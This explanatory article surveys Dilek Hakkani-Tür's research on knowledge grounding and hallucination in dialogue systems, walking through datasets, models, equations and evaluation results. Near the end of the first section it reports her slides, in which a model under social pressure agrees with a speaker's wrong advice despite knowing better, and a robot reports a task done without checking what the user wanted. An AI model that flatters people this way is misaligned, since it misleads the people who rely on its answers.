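# Dilek Hakkani-Tür on knowledge grounding and factual consistency in dialogue generation

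## Grounded dialogue and why factual errors matter in an assistant

Dilek Hakkani-Tür is a computer scientist who works on conversational AI, or systems that talk with people. According to her University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign faculty page, the Siebel School's *Dilek Hakkani-Tur*, she has worked mostly in industry, at AT&T Labs from 2001, then at the International Computer Science Institute, Microsoft Research and Google Research, and from 2018 to 2023 at Amazon Alexa AI, where she was a senior principal scientist. She is now a professor at Illinois, where she and Gokhan Tur founded the ConvAI@UIUC Lab in 2024. Five papers from her Alexa years mark the stages of her work on factual replies. She is the last author on all five, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Her group of co-authors stayed fairly stable, with Behnam Hedayatnia on the first four papers, Yang Liu on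 the last four, and Karthik Gopalakrishnan and Seokhwan Kim on three each. The papers give the team's position, so her own has to come from her posts and talks.

The papers all concern knowledge grounding, which means making a system's reply depend on a supplied piece of text, called the knowledge snippet. A snippet might be a sentence from Wikipedia or an entry in a hotel's FAQ.

### Why a fluent reply can lack support

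A neural response generator takes in the conversation so far and produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If $x$ is the conversation and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

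Engineers train a dialogue model on many human conversations, adjusting its weights to make the replies people gave more probable. This procedure doesn't check replies against facts. If a user asks whether a particular hotel takes dogs, the model may well give "yes, up to 20 pounds" a high probability because many pet policies read like that. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) used the phrase "generate and hope" for models that answer from what training has stored in their weights.

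Cleaner training text would not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare generating text with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: take the probability it assigns to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. They prove that the share of errors in what the model generates obeys

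$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the sorter is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern lets anyone deduce a stranger's birthday, so the sorter fails on people missing from the training text, and each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and his co-authors expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. A hotel's pet policy is a similar kind of fact, but it has fewer possible answers, which weakens the bound.

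Grounding adds a relevant snippet $k$, which the system first has to find, to the input alongside the conversation, so each factor in the product becomes $p(y_t \mid x, k, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The reply can then include facts that were missing from the training text or have changed since, and anyone can check the reply against the snippet. But the training goal is still to make the human reply probable. The snippet makes its own content more likely to appear in the reply, but it doesn't rule out any other content. If the search step fetches the wrong snippet, the model may also repeat an irrelevant fact accurately.

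### Wizard of Wikipedia

Training a model to use a snippet requires conversations that record what each speaker was drawing on. Dinan and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, objected that earlier datasets paired dialogue with text the speakers had not been working from, which left it unclear when the knowledge was useful. So they had crowdworkers talk in pairs, with one playing a curious "apprentice" and the other a "wizard" who could see Wikipedia passages that a search system had matched to the topic and the last two turns. Before each reply, the wizard selected the one sentence the reply would be based on, or chose "no sentence used".

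The result was 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics that include commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues kept 58 topics out of the training data to test models on unfamiliar topics.

Researchers use the term "gold knowledge" for the sentence the wizard clicked on. It records one person's choice, and in many cases another sentence would probably have worked as well. In the original experiments, the best model picked the same sentence as the human 25.5% of the time on familiar topics, compared with 2.7% for a random pick.

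Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to parrot the source sentence but to present it in a fun and engaging way, and the wizards mixed facts with personal feelings. The human replies used as training targets can therefore contain things the source sentence does not, and a model that imitates them well will learn to add things too. This hardly matters in a casual chat about a topic such as cheese.

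### Consistent, correct, hallucinated

*Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2020), the assistant paper among the five, includes a harder case, in which a user asks whether a hotel takes dogs. The hotel's FAQ entry reads: "Pets are permitted. But charges may be applicable." The agent answers that the user could stay there "with a fee".

The vocabulary for judging such an answer comes from Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*. A reply is factually *consistent* if it accurately conveys the snippet, whether or not the snippet is true. It is factually *correct* if it agrees with the facts of the world. *Hallucination* is information that neither the conversation nor the snippet contains, and it counts as hallucination even if it happens to be true. Some replies make no claim to check, and those the team calls non-verifiable. Applied to the hotel,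 the terms come out roughly like this:

| Reply about the hotel | Against the snippet | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, though there may be a charge." | Consistent | Correct if the FAQ is up to date |
| "Yes, for a fee." | Slightly beyond it: "may" has become "will" | Correct if the hotel does charge |
| "Yes, up to 20 pounds." | Hallucinated: the snippet has no weight limit | Correct only if the hotel happens to have that rule |
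| "Travelling with a dog is such fun!" | Non-verifiable | Nothing to check |

The 20-pound figure appears earlier in the same example, when the user asks about taking a dog on a train and the train's FAQ allows dogs and cats up to that weight. If a model applied that limit to the hotel, a search for matching words would miss the error, because the words are in the conversation even though the claim about the hotel is not.

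Santhanam and colleagues use "consistent" in two slightly different senses. They scored consistency on three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) and hallucination as a separate yes or no, so a reply can be both consistent and hallucinated. In one of their examples, the snippet names Novak Djokovic among tennis's "Big Four", and the reply adds that he has played among the world's top ten. The reply is labeled "yes" for both consistency and hallucination, which implies that a consistent reply only has to avoid contradicting the snippet. Their running text, however, describes hallucinated replies as inconsistent with the knowledge, which implies that the snippet must support the reply. Under the looser sense, even "up to 20 pounds" might pass, since the snippet does not deny it. The stricter sense would better serve the guest with a 40-pound dog, who now books elsewhere because of that reply.

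### From dull replies to false ones

The Alexa team turned to grounding because existing models often gave generic replies that lacked interesting content. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of the five papers, went to the Interspeech conference in September 2019, although its preprint carries a later date. It aimed to help researchers build socialbots, which are systems for open-domain dialogue, or social conversation with no task to complete. The team asked people to rate whether each of its own models' replies was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, how well it used the knowledge, and whether they would want to go on talking, but did not ask them whether the reply was accurate.

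Hakkani-Tür announced the dataset in an Amazon Science post, *Amazon releases data set of annotated conversations to aid development of socialbots*. The hard problems she then listed were moving naturally between topics, selecting and enriching knowledge, and blending fact with opinion; she did not include factual error.

In early 2020, the team was still trying to make dialogue livelier. *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) opens with two people chatting about cold benches at football games. An ungrounded model might reply "yeah", while a grounded one can mention that the NFL has no official rule against female players. The paper attributes the dullness to the training objective described above, which favours safe replies that would fit almost anywhere. Having nothing specific to draw on can lead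 a model either to stay vague or to make something up, and in 2019 and early 2020 the team was writing about the vagueness.

*Beyond Domain APIs*, in mid-2020, moved the setting to task-oriented dialogue, where the user wants to get something done. Booking assistants worked through APIs, the fixed interfaces by which a program queries a hotel or restaurant database. They could reserve a room but could not tell the guest where to park, whether children were welcome or what the cancellation policy was. The answers were often on the hotel's own website. Kim and colleagues wanted to save users from having to look there, and the problem they describe is the interruption to the conversation. They mention aiming for "factually accurate responses" in passing, while distinguishing their task from plain question answering. Still, the change of setting made mistakes more serious, since people act on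 information such as a cancellation policy.

The 2021 study is the first of the five to focus on error. In their introduction, Santhanam and colleagues warn that incorrect information lowers the quality of a reply and "can even be critical" in domains such as politics, medicine or finance. They tested replies that four sizes of the language model GPT-2 generated for 100 conversations sampled from Wizard of Wikipedia, so their figures measure how often models depart from a snippet in casual conversation. Such departures would plausibly do harm in a clinic or a bank, but the researchers assumed this and did not test it.

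Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023) start *KILM* by observing that large language models are "notorious for hallucinating" text that is factually incorrect or hard to verify. This use of "hallucination" is different from the team's in 2021, when they measured it against a snippet and the conversation, so even a true statement could count. Figures for "hallucination" from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. The 2023 wording is about falsehood and checkability in general, which suits a paper on parametric knowledge, the knowledge a model stores in its weights. One reason Xu and colleagues give for working on the weights is that a retrieval-based system has only the model to rely on when it retrieves nothing.

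### Reliability, and her own words

None of the five papers' introductions gives the reliability of deployed assistants as its purpose. Kim and colleagues come close when they list what most virtual assistants cannot answer, and Santhanam and colleagues come closer in their sentence on medicine and finance. "Reliability" is a reader's summary of the five papers. It fits the 2021 and 2023 papers fairly well, the mid-2020 one in part, and the first two hardly at all.

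According to the research statement on Hakkani-Tür's faculty page, the team's knowledge-grounded models ran in socialbots that talked with Alexa users as part of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition. The statement gives no error rates for those conversations. The published Topical-Chat data doesn't include any of them, because crowdworkers wrote all of it.

By the spring of 2023, Hakkani-Tür was speaking publicly about hallucination herself. The abstract of her invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Dialogue Research in the Era of LLMs*, lists it first among the limitations of large language models, before bias and lack of interpretability. The remedies it names include injecting knowledge during training or use and retrieving it with tools. Much of what her team had been building used these approaches.

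Hakkani-Tür's 2026 statements address products more directly. In *Towards Accountable Conversational Agents for Task Completion* (Hakkani-Tür, 2026), the slides of a February talk, she lists hallucinations and sycophancy among the issues that hold such systems back, and concludes that a prototype that works in a demonstration is still far from a product that can cope with real use. In one slide, a household robot told to make a salad picks lettuce and tomatoes, chops them and reports that it has finished, without asking what the user wanted in the salad. She described a related problem in text when Illinois announced CEDAR, a project on language model failures funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In the Siebel School's *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, she said that dialogue models "hallucinate speaker names, invent conversation details" and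 fill gaps with assumptions nobody stated, and that the problem grows in longer dialogues. These errors fit the 2021 definition, with the conversation itself as the text the model departs from.

The abstract of her August keynote at SIGDIAL, the main meeting of dialogue researchers, mentions both more reliable agents and risks for "deployed systems" (SIGDIAL, *Keynote Speaker*, 2026). Those risks are safety weaknesses that grow over many turns, a wider subject than factual error. Her slides, *Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (Hakkani-Tür, 2026), include one case that bears closely on factual error. Asked whether "just block and ignore him" is the correct advice for a friend whose private details someone has published online, a model answers no and recommends documenting and reporting the abuse. When the same words are presented as a second speaker's remark and the model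 is asked whether that speaker is correct, it agrees with the speaker, even though it has the knowledge it needs to answer correctly. She concludes that agents need to hold to their knowledge and policies under social pressure, which supplying the right snippet does not ensure by itself.

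## Experiments that give a dialogue model knowledge

The Alexa team tried two ways of giving a model facts. In Topical-Chat and the policy-driven work, the model received a snippet in its input. In KILM, the team trained facts into the weights and tested the model in conversation without a snippet. Human raters judged the replies in all three studies, but only those in KILM checked whether the replies were true.

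### Choosing the snippet with hindsight

Wizard of Wikipedia gave one speaker the knowledge and had the other ask questions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wanted conversations closer to ordinary talk, where either person may know something the other doesn't. They picked 300 popular entities (named things such as people and films) that users had mentioned to earlier socialbots. For each entity, they took the introduction of its Wikipedia article and eight to ten fun facts from Reddit. They also gathered 3,088 Washington Post articles that each mentioned at least three of the entities. Each reading set combined material linked to one article, and each crowdworker had a reading set on screen while chatting.

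The pairs of reading sets came in four designs. In the two symmetric designs, both partners read the same text, which included the newspaper article in one design but not the other. In the two asymmetric designs, both partners read the article. In one of these, they also got different fun facts. In the other, one partner got the first paragraph or two of each Wikipedia introduction, while the other got a summary of the whole introduction. Partners had to talk for at least 20 turns and mark each message with the section of the reading set they had used, or with "personal knowledge". The team collected 11,319 conversations.

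A section can hold many sentences, so the team used a formula to guess which one lay behind each message:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k_i} \frac{x_{j+1} \cdot k_i}{\|x_{j+1}\|\,\|k_i\|}$$

Here $x_{j+1}$ is the reply the person wrote and $k_i$ is the $i$-th sentence in their reading set. Both are written as TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts weighted toward words that few other sentences contain. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they share no words and approaches 1 as their wording converges. The formula therefore picks the sentence whose distinctive words best match the human reply.

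Choosing the snippet that shares the most words with the human reply is a sensible way to label finished conversations, but the team also did this when testing their models. An assistant in use has no human reply to compare against, and the team acknowledges that selecting a snippet without one is an open problem. Word overlap between the model's reply and the human's rose from 0.16 to 0.22 once the model had a snippet. Some of that rise probably comes from the selection method, since the formula had picked the snippet for the words it shared with that same human reply.

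The models were small Transformers, the standard neural network for text, and the team trained some of them on books first. For the human evaluation, two people rated each reply to 150 test conversations.

| Source of the reply | Use of the snippet (0 to 3) | Comprehensible (0 to 1) | On topic (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Model without snippet | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
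| Model with snippet | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Pre-trained model without snippet | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Pre-trained model with snippet | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The near-zero scores provide little useful information because those models never saw the snippet. The gap with the human score is more informative, since even with hindsight the models used the snippet less than half as well as people did. The model that used it most was also the hardest to understand, possibly because such a small network had trouble fitting a written sentence into a chat. That model also did worse when the team gave it more than 32 tokens of conversation, which they attributed to difficulty picking out the relevant tokens.

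Since nobody asked the raters about truth, a reply could score 3 for working in a fun fact and then add a false date. On whether replies were interesting, the raters agreed too poorly for the team to report the scores. (Researchers later used human ratings of Topical-Chat replies to test language models as judges.)

### A plan for each sentence

The full system built by Hedayatnia and colleagues selected knowledge without hindsight. It compared the candidate snippets with the latest turn of the conversation and used the best match only if the similarity was above 0.2, a threshold the researchers set by hand.

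The system then made an action plan with one frame for each sentence of the reply. A frame can hold a dialogue act (what the sentence does, such as acknowledge, state or ask), a topic, a snippet, and a flag that switches the snippet on or off. In the team's football example, the plan is feedback, statement, question, statement. The resulting reply agrees that a cold bench would be unpleasant and asks whether the other person follows the NFL before it mentions the rule about female players, so the rule doesn't come up abruptly.

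A decision tree, also written by hand, chose the dialogue acts. Its inputs were the last act in the conversation and whether the selected snippet had changed since the previous turn. The generator was a fine-tuned version of GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and it worked one sentence at a time. If $D$ is the conversation and $f_m$ the frame for sentence $m$, then

$$s_m \sim p(s \mid D, s_1, \dots, s_{m-1}, f_m).$$

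The system adds each finished sentence to the conversation before generating the next. An ordinary generator also builds on its earlier sentences, but this system's instructions change with each sentence.

To test whether the model followed its instructions, the team used plans derived from the human replies and checked the output by hand. The best version carried out 80.6% of the planned dialogue acts and incorporated the snippet correctly 52.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% and 30.8% for a version that generated sentence by sentence without planned acts. The plan helped with both, but the model still failed to convey the snippet in nearly half the cases where it was supposed to, which would be a poor rate for information such as a hotel's cancellation policy. The figure also measures only whether the reply included the snippet's content, so a reply that conveyed the snippet but added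 made-up details could still count as a success.

In the main human evaluation, crowdworkers looked at 200 conversations and picked the more appropriate of two replies. The hand-written policy won 40.8% of comparisons with a model that had a snippet but no plan, and lost 28.9%. A policy that the team trained on the data won 25.1% of comparisons with the same model and lost 39.2%. The team suspects that this policy learned little about the other acts because plain statements were so common in the data. Against human replies, the hand-written policy won 16.7%, tied 35.3% and lost 48.0%.

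This is decent evidence that developers can control the form of a reply with a few rules. It is very little evidence of accuracy, because a fluent false statement may well seem "appropriate". The plan can also include a statement when no snippet has met the threshold, which leaves the model with only its weights to draw on.

### Training descriptions into the weights

Xu and colleagues tried to improve what the model relies on in that situation. They further trained BART, a language model that learns by repairing damaged text, on a modified Wikipedia.

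In a Wikipedia sentence about a comic book series starring the Joker, his name links to an article on the character, which has the short description "fictional character throughout the DC Universe". KILM puts markers around the name and inserts the article's title and description right after it, between separate markers. It then replaces the whole insertion with a single mask, and BART has to restore the inserted text. The surrounding sentence matters because a name like *Titanic* could mean either the ship or the film.

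If the insertion consists of tokens $k_1, \dots, k_L$, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kn} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(k_l \mid X, y_{<l}, \theta)\right],$$

where $X$ is the masked text, $y_{<l}$ is everything the model should have written before $k_l$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Training minimises a weighted sum,

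$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{kn} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{gaps} + w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{copy},$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{gaps}$ covers BART's usual gaps and $\mathcal{L}_{copy}$ covers text the model only has to copy. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1 and follow the share of the text that each part takes up. Xu and her co-authors kept the old tasks so that BART wouldn't forget its existing skills. The training covered more than 2.3 million entities, and 40.5% of them turned up only once. Afterwards, when the team supplied the markers, the smaller model reproduced a description word for word about 38% of the time.

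For the dialogue test, the team fine-tuned BART with and without KILM on Wizard of Wikipedia but withheld the source sentences. Raters compared the smaller models' replies to 100 conversations from each test set and searched the internet to check them. Because the models had no source sentences, "not hallucinated" meant factually correct, and it counted only for replies that contained factual information. The win rate rose from 48.4 for plain BART to 60.3 for KILM on familiar topics ($p < 0.05$), and from 46.6 to 58.8 on unfamiliar ones ($p < 0.07$, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05).

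Ties counted as wins for both models, so the rates on familiar topics add up to 108.7%, and KILM's 60.3% includes ties. The ties cancel out in the difference between the two rates, so KILM won outright about 12 percentage points more often than BART.

In one conversation, plain BART credited *The Simpsons* to "Homer Simpson and Matt Groening", while KILM correctly named only Groening. In another, BART called skiing the most popular sport in the world, while KILM's response was about not being a big fan of it. Xu and colleagues note that KILM sometimes hallucinates less by including a bit less information, although they found the two models similarly informative overall.

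A control helps show how much of the gain comes from KILM's special format. The team trained another copy of BART for the same number of steps on Wikipedia plus plain sentences of the form "[entity] is [description]". It matched KILM on the automatic dialogue scores. Word overlap with the human replies was 19.3 for both on familiar topics, and 18.0 against 17.9 on unfamiliar ones. The human raters never saw the control's replies, which might have contained just as few hallucinations, so the 12-point gain can't be attributed to the markers and masks. The format did matter for working out which entity a name refers to, a task very close to KILM's training. KILM averaged 75.3 on that task, plain BART 42.7 and the control 30.9.

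Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the human replies, rose from 17.1 to 21.5 on familiar topics. The team's explanation is that the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are often unfaithful to their sources, so a more truthful model should assign them lower probability. That may explain part of the increase, but perplexity rose by the same amount in the control. A simpler possibility is that extra training on an encyclopedia makes any model a bit worse at predicting chat.

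On trivia questions, the main version of KILM mostly did worse than plain BART when the prompt contained no example questions. With a single example, the smaller KILM model scored 6.95% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 2.19% for BART. An example shows the model what kind of answer to give, so this isn't purely a test of memory. But the model's weights were the same with and without the example, and how much it got out of them depended heavily on the prompt.

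### Wrong answers from models that hold the right ones

Later researchers measured this gap directly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on trivia. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it got the question right six times out of six. Then they asked again with a different introduction, such as a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions now got a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after a prompt that asked for truthful answers. (The first test included three worked examples and the second only one, which could account for some of the errors.)

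To check whether these errors differ from a simple lack of knowledge, the researchers recorded the models' internal activations on right and wrong answers, then added the average difference to the activations while the model answered. This method supplies no outside facts. On one of the two question sets, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only about 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Most of the errors remained, but the gap between the two groups supports the distinction.

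Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew came with high certainty, measured by the probabilities the model gave its answer or by how much its answers varied. An assistant that looked things up only when it was unsure would miss these errors. The researchers deliberately provoked the errors, using short questions and no documents, so the percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary conversation.

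Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same gap in much stronger models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, since superseded, had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

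Storing more facts may not help a model much if it can't produce the ones it has already stored. Suppose a model has stored 96 facts out of 100 but can produce only 70 of them when asked. Storing the other four would bring it to 74 at most. Stored facts can fail to appear because training on a sentence makes its content more probable after text that resembles that sentence. If a user phrases the question quite differently, a common wrong answer can still be more probable. KILM reproduced descriptions fairly well when the prompt contained its markers, but conversations don't contain them.

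BART was far smaller than these models and surely lacked many of the facts its users might ask about, so it was reasonable for the KILM team to try adding knowledge. Size alone doesn't ensure factual reliability either. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests for it, found that larger open models answer more questions correctly but don't consistently hallucinate less.

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In an experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned new facts through question-and-answer training, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy held steady. KILM's training was different but had a similar, smaller side effect. In a fill-in-the-blank test on people's birth dates and birthplaces,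 the smaller model's accuracy fell from 5.70% to 4.02%. KILM trains on Wikipedia's short descriptions, which for people mostly give nationality and occupation.

This work also suggests another explanation for KILM's dialogue result. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites several controlled studies in which fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it hallucinate more. Fine-tuning on Wizard of Wikipedia without the source sentences is similar, since it trains BART to state facts it may never have learned. Training on Wikipedia first would make fewer of those facts new to the model. If that is why KILM hallucinated less, the plain-text control should have improved just as much. Human ratings of the control's replies would have tested this.

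Other researchers try to improve a model's access to facts it already stores. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can do this without adding facts, by rewarding the model on the rare occasions when it produces the right answer. This can't work if the model never produces the right answer. Reasoning before answering also helps. Calderon and colleagues found that it let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not produce directly. But Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) showed in *Thinking to Recall* that a model that makes up a fact while reasoning is more likely to end on a wrong answer.

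Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to KILM in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced names with placeholders throughout the training text, so that their models learned the language but very little about any particular person or place. Given passages from a Wikipedia search, one such model scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7% for a matching model trained on ordinary text, and it declined to answer more often. When the search missed the right passage, it still scored higher, at 62.7 against 54.3. These were small models that the researchers fine-tuned for each test, and without a passage they could answer almost nothing. That may matter little for a question about one hotel's pet policy, since the answer has to come from the hotel.

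## Answering assistant users from documents

In *Beyond Domain APIs*, Kim and colleagues assumed a working booking system and added a second branch that uses FAQ pages to answer questions the booking system does not handle.

### From question to reply

Let $U_t$ be the recent conversation, ending with the user's latest turn $u_t$, and let $K$ be the collection of snippets. The system first decides whether the turn needs the new branch at all:

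$$f_1(U_t \mid K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } k \in K \text{ satisfies } u_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the result is 1, it checks each snippet for relevance and keeps the ones that pass:

$$f_2(U_t, k_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k_i \text{ is relevant to } U_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{K}_t = \{k_i \in K : f_2(U_t, k_i) = 1\}.$$

Finally, it writes the reply from the conversation and the selected snippets, $f_3(U_t, \tilde{K}_t) = \tilde{u}_{t+1}$. Selection returns a set because one question can need several snippets. When the user with the dog asks whether either of two hotels would accept the dog, the answer depends on one FAQ entry from each hotel.

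The team built its dataset by extending MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of written conversations about booking hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. One crowdworker marked where a question on a given subject would fit into a conversation, others wrote the question, and another turned the FAQ entry into a conversational answer. This produced 9,072 new exchanges linked to 938 snippets. Sixty of the snippets applied to a whole domain, such as trains, and each of the other 878 applied to one of 108 hotels and restaurants.

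The team built simple baselines for each step. A fine-tuned BERT, a language model suited to classifying text, detected FAQ questions with 99.8% accuracy, though the team warned that it might be this accurate only on similar data. For selection, another BERT model ranked the right snippet first 83.4% of the time, compared with 51.1% for TF-IDF word matching. That test was fairly easy, since the model was given the hotel or restaurant the question was about and had only about eight snippets per place to choose from.

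To test the last step separately, the team gave a small GPT-2 model the gold snippet and compared it with a version that had no snippet. Crowdworkers saw the snippet and picked the more accurate of the two replies. The model with the snippet won 22.55% of the 980 comparisons, lost 17.04% and tied 60.41%, a small margin for a model whose input contained the answer. A tie could also mean that both replies were equally bad. The team attributed the result to a lack of variety in the FAQ entries, which meant a model could often rely on what it had memorised in training.

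Two of the paper's examples show that the benefit was uneven. According to one snippet, the Varsity Restaurant prefers cash and takes MasterCard and Visa for purchases of at least 20 dollars. Without the snippet, the model replied that the restaurant took all major credit cards, which would mislead customers who planned to use American Express or to charge less than 20 dollars. With the snippet, it replied that the restaurant accepts cash, which is consistent with the snippet but leaves out the cards and the minimum. The human reply also mentioned only cash.

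The other example concerns the Yippee Noodle Bar, where only street parking is available. The model given this snippet still generated "Yes it does", which a driver would take to mean that the restaurant has its own parking. The model without the snippet generated a garbled sentence about the restaurant not offering "parking for parking", which was closer to the truth.

### A competition in an unfamiliar city

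The team then ran the task as a track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), a competition for dialogue researchers. The track drew 24 teams and 105 entries. The training conversations were an enlarged version of the MultiWOZ data, but about half of the test questions came from new conversations about San Francisco, some spoken. These came with 9,139 snippets that no team had trained on. Kim and colleagues report that the baseline did substantially worse on the San Francisco data than on the familiar data, while the top two systems did slightly better.

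The competition scored each system on the whole chain, so a missed question also cost points for selection and for the reply. If $\bar{s}$ is a system's average score on the questions it detected, and $F$ is its detection score, which combines how many of the questions it caught with how many of its detections were right, the scoring rule works out as

$$S = F \times \bar{s}.$$

Dividing by $F$ therefore recovers the average rating on the detected questions, shown in the last column.

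| Source of the reply | Right snippet ranked first | Rated accuracy (out of 5) | Accuracy on detected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 3.72 | 3.93 |
| Winning entry | 92.4% | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.59 | 4.59 |

About a quarter of the winner's gain in rated accuracy came from detecting more of the questions, and the rest came from answering them better.

Human judges rated the best entries from 12 finalists for accuracy and for how naturally they fitted the conversation. To find out which step mattered most, Kim and colleagues compared the finalists' ranking by average human rating with their ranking on each automatic measure. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 for selection, 0.77 for detection and 0.65 for BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the human reply. The team concluded that selection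 was the key task.

The human ratings and the selection scores both contain the factor $F$, which could inflate the correlation between them. Dividing $F$ out of the published figures strengthens the case for selection, whose correlation is still 0.86. The correlation for detection falls to about −0.38, so its high published value seems to have come from the scoring rule.

The correlation of 0.86 is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 systems. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.96, which includes the figures for both other measures. The published scores give a correlation of only 0.59 between selection and accuracy when naturalness is left out. One finalist came eleventh in selection and third in accuracy. The low figure for BLEU-1 may only show that word overlap is a poor measure of a reply. The teams with the best selectors may also have had the best reply models. To show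 that selection was the bottleneck, someone would have to keep the reply model fixed and change only the snippets it received.

### Linking the sentences of a document

*Enhanced Knowledge Selection for Grounded Dialogues via Document Semantic Graphs* (Li, Namazifar and colleagues, 2022), with Hakkani-Tür as last author, includes such a comparison, although for open-domain dialogue. Li and colleagues objected that selectors usually score each sentence by itself and ignore how the sentences of a document connect.

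Their system first parses each sentence into a small graph of who did what to whom. It then merges nodes that refer to the same person or thing, which links sentences about the same character. It also links each sentence to its neighbours. For each candidate sentence, it adds a node representing that sentence together with the last two turns of the conversation. A neural network passes information along the links and then scores the candidates. In one of the paper's examples, the user mentions a film character, Mac, firing into the jungle. The system selects a different sentence about Mac, in which he sees a humanlike distortion with flashing green eyes, and the reply gives this as his reason for shooting.

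On Holl-E, a set of conversations about films, the graph raised the share of correct first choices from 34.3% to 37.7%. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it raised the share from 26.3% to 30.8% for unfamiliar topics but didn't help on familiar ones (29.4%, against 30.1% without the graph). A simpler graph that linked only whole sentences and their sources reached 35.6% on Holl-E. Adding the merged mentions raised this to 37.0%, and the detailed grammatical links added less than one point.

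Li and her co-authors then fed different snippets to the same GPT-2 reply model. On Holl-E, word overlap with the human reply was 40.2 with the ordinary selector, 42.5 with the graph and 75.9 with the gold snippet. On unfamiliar Wikipedia topics, the figures were 20.0, 20.4 and 30.5. Better snippets clearly changed the replies, and both selectors scored far below the gold snippet. That gap is partly artificial, because the human speaker was drawing on the gold snippet, so any reply based on it will tend to share the human's words. The team didn't test the graph on FAQs, where it would have fewer links to use because entries are short and mostly independent.

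Outside researchers had already tried a graph on the assistant task. For the next year's competition, DSTC10, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a selector that considers all the snippets together. In *GKS*, they report that it beat several leading models on the DSTC9 data. Their paper came out before Li's, so it shows the influence of the competition and its data rather than of Li's work.

### When the documents disagree

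*What do others think?* (Zhao, Gella and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2020 task to subjective questions, using customer reviews as the knowledge. Reviews can give several answers to a question, such as how good a hotel's wifi is, whereas an FAQ gives one. The paper explicitly follows the earlier pipeline and adds a step to identify which hotel or restaurant the user means. Hakkani-Tür is again the last author.

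The dataset has 19,696 questions with answers, drawing on 1,430 reviews of 143 hotels and restaurants. Crowdworkers wrote the reviews for the dataset, each with an assigned persona and set of opinions. A question needs about four review sentences on average, and the answer should reflect the balance of opinion among them. Factual consistency therefore has to be checked against all the relevant sentences, because a reply that accurately repeats one glowing review is misleading if the other four guests complained. A selector that misses some of these sentences distorts the answer.

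Language models were poor at conveying the balance of opinion, even when given all the relevant review sentences. In one example, a user asked whether the Cityroomz hotel has strong water pressure in the shower, and none of the five review sentences was favourable. GPT-2's answer was still that reviews were mixed, with some guests finding the pressure very good. The answer from BART, which the team also used for KILM, included one satisfied guest who was not in the reviews.

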